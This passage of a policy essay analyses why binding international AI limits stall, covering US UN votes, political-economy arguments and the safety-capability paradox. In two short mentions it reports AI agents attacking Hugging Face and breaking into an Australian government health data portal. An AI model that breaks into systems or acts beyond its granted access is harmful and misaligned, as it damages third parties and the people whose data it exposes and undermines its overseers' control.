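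American votes on other subjects provide further, but limited, evidence of revisionist motives. The committee that approved Russia's AI draft in November 2026 also approved a text on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to three. The United States said it could not support the text because it referred to meetings held in Tehran, according to EconoTimes. It also voted against a text on trade and development, joined only by Argentina and Israel, and argued that some of the discussion belonged in the World Trade Organization. A technological lead cannot explain opposition to cooperation on dust storms, but the objection about Tehran concerns Iran more than the UN, and wanting trade discussed in the World Trade Organization is hardly an attack on the existing order.

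Commercial interest explains some of the other resistance. In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to eight to endorse a court opinion on states' duty to prevent climate change. The United States had urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the proposal, according to WTOP News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026), another Associated Press report. State Department guidance to American embassies said that adoption could pose a major threat to US industry. The United States, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, which all produce a great deal of oil, voted against the proposal.

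The climate vote also suggests why a government might oppose a body that has no power over it. The court's opinion was advisory, but within a year it became the basis for a nonbinding resolution urging states that had broken the law to pay "full reparation". An American official could still conclude that expert findings lead to political demands and that it is easier to oppose the experts at the start.

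We can test how much the revisionist label adds by comparing Trump's government with the one before it. The Biden administration worked through international institutions, sponsored the Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI and took part in the first two AI summits. But like Trump's government, it did not agree to binding limits on advanced models. At home, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, its main executive order on AI put few binding constraints on developers. The United States changed its attitude to the UN greatly in 2025 but its position on limits much less. The comparison is imperfect because models were less capable under Biden and the case for limiting them was weaker.

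Calling the United States revisionist therefore helps explain why it opposed a panel that could not restrict it, but does little to explain why there are no binding limits, because a status quo government with the same lead might also have refused them.

### Political economy

Wilkinson and colleagues blame the failure of AI governance on the political economy of AI, meaning who owns the technology, who profits from it and who could regulate it. They argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot give inspectors access to confidential models and training processes. Companies resist rules that would raise their costs or reveal their methods. Governments that might challenge them have fewer experts and far less money. The paper compares the €1 billion set aside to enforce the European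 Union's AI Act with an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion in 2026.

This explanation also applies to states that hardly anybody calls revisionist. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's requirements for the models that other AI products are built on, because they feared their companies would become less competitive. The British government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment. Many poorer countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. If revisionist states were the main cause of the stalemate, we would expect these governments to push harder for limits.

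The argument about American incentives is too simple, however. American law can make American models safer but not Chinese ones, so a government that fears Chinese AI, as Bessent says his does, has a reason to want an agreement that restrains both countries. It will refuse only if it expects to lose more from limits on its own companies than it gains from limits on China's. The claim about China is also untested, because nobody has published an inspection proposal that Beijing could accept or reject.

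Political economy covers efforts to guard a lead, pressure from companies, mistrust and weak institutions, so it would fit almost any failure to agree. A negotiator needs to know which of these matters most to choose a remedy, because compensation might satisfy a company but would not reassure a general who fears falling behind.

Wilkinson and colleagues thought a crisis was the most likely way out of the stalemate, just as the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led governments to agree on safety rules that Cold War tensions had blocked. Four months after they published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and two months after that the United States and China agreed on the incident channel. This sequence fits their argument, although Bessent had announced plans for talks before the attack. The two countries promised to warn each other but set no limit on what either may build. According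 to VOA, McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows.

### How far AI safety is a collective good

All this assumes that AI safety is a collective good. Blomquist and colleagues found in a 2025 study for an Oxford research group that this is only partly true. A low risk of disaster is one, since the harm from accidents is not confined to the countries that build the systems. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

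Making AI safe takes computing power and skilled staff, which are scarce, so one project's use of them leaves less for another. It also takes safety tools, which a government or company can keep secret. Knowledge is easier to share, but it can also help a rival. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, a method for seeing how a model reaches its answers helps engineers find dangerous behaviour, but it may also help them build a more powerful model.

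| Fairly easy to separate from capability | Closely tied to capability |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful output | Research on making advanced systems pursue the intended goals |
| Testing procedures and documentation standards | Tests that need sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Improvements in reliability |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves |

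Items on the left are close to ordinary collective goods, and a state gives up little by sharing them. Items on the right can improve the product, so companies have a reason to pay for them and governments have a reason to keep them from rivals. The study is a conceptual analysis, so it does not measure how much of the risk each group would remove. If the most important research is on the right, sharing everything on the left would leave most of the danger in place.

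A state may provide some safety out of self-interest. Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's exception for a member that benefits enough from a shared good to provide it alone. The United States might test its models thoroughly because an accident would hurt Americans first, and other countries would benefit too. The exception applies best to research in which one breakthrough can help everybody. It applies less well to basic safeguards, because a dangerous system developed in one careless country can harm all the others.

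Binding limits are harder still to agree on, because they affect both a shared danger and the advantage each country hopes to gain. In the example of the race, the leader refuses a slowdown only when it expects the follower to overtake it. It can therefore refuse without wanting the world to be unsafe or disliking the institutions that would enforce the agreement. A slowdown that preserved the gap between the two countries would serve both, but neither can easily guarantee this, since a pause in training does not stop the follower from building data centres or copying published ideas.

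This weakens the case for applying the strong form of the claim about revisionist states to AI. When a solution would both strengthen the international order and cost a government its lead, the government could be refusing for either reason. The UN panel is a better test because it poses so little threat to the American lead, and it also provides the strongest evidence that the United States objects to international authority.

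### What votes and speeches can establish

A government casts one vote on a whole text, so the vote alone doesn't show which parts it opposes. Ukraine objected to just one member of the UN's AI panel, but its vote could easily be mistaken for scepticism about AI governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the United States opposed the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that its objection was negotiable. But the United States also complained that AI lay outside the UN's mandate, and changing the panel's membership would not resolve that.

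An action is useful evidence of a motive only if it is more likely under that motive than under the alternatives. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that Russia acted in Geneva from military interest alone or also from hostility to the international order. Either kind of government would almost certainly have tried to weaken the text, so Russia's attempt to do so leaves the odds unchanged. If a hostile government would object to the observers six times in ten, and one with only military interests three times in ten, the objection raises the chance of hostility from 1/2 to 2/3. These numbers are invented, and others could be reasonable.

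Speeches are weaker evidence than votes because governments choose reasons that sound good to their audience. Trump's remarks about the American lead may have been aimed partly at voters at home, and Fu's criticism of monopoly was aimed partly at poorer countries. A government's instructions to its own diplomats are more revealing. The State Department's guidance on the climate resolution told embassies what to argue for and why, so it is good evidence that industry mattered to that decision. A similar document about the AI panel would be stronger evidence than Lovelace's speech.

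The new chip rule may cost American companies sales, so it is fairly strong evidence that Washington cares about its lead. Opposing the panel did the United States little harm beyond an embarrassing defeat, and sponsoring a resolution did Russia even less. Neither act shows how far either government would go to stop an AI agreement that other states wanted and could carry out without its participation.
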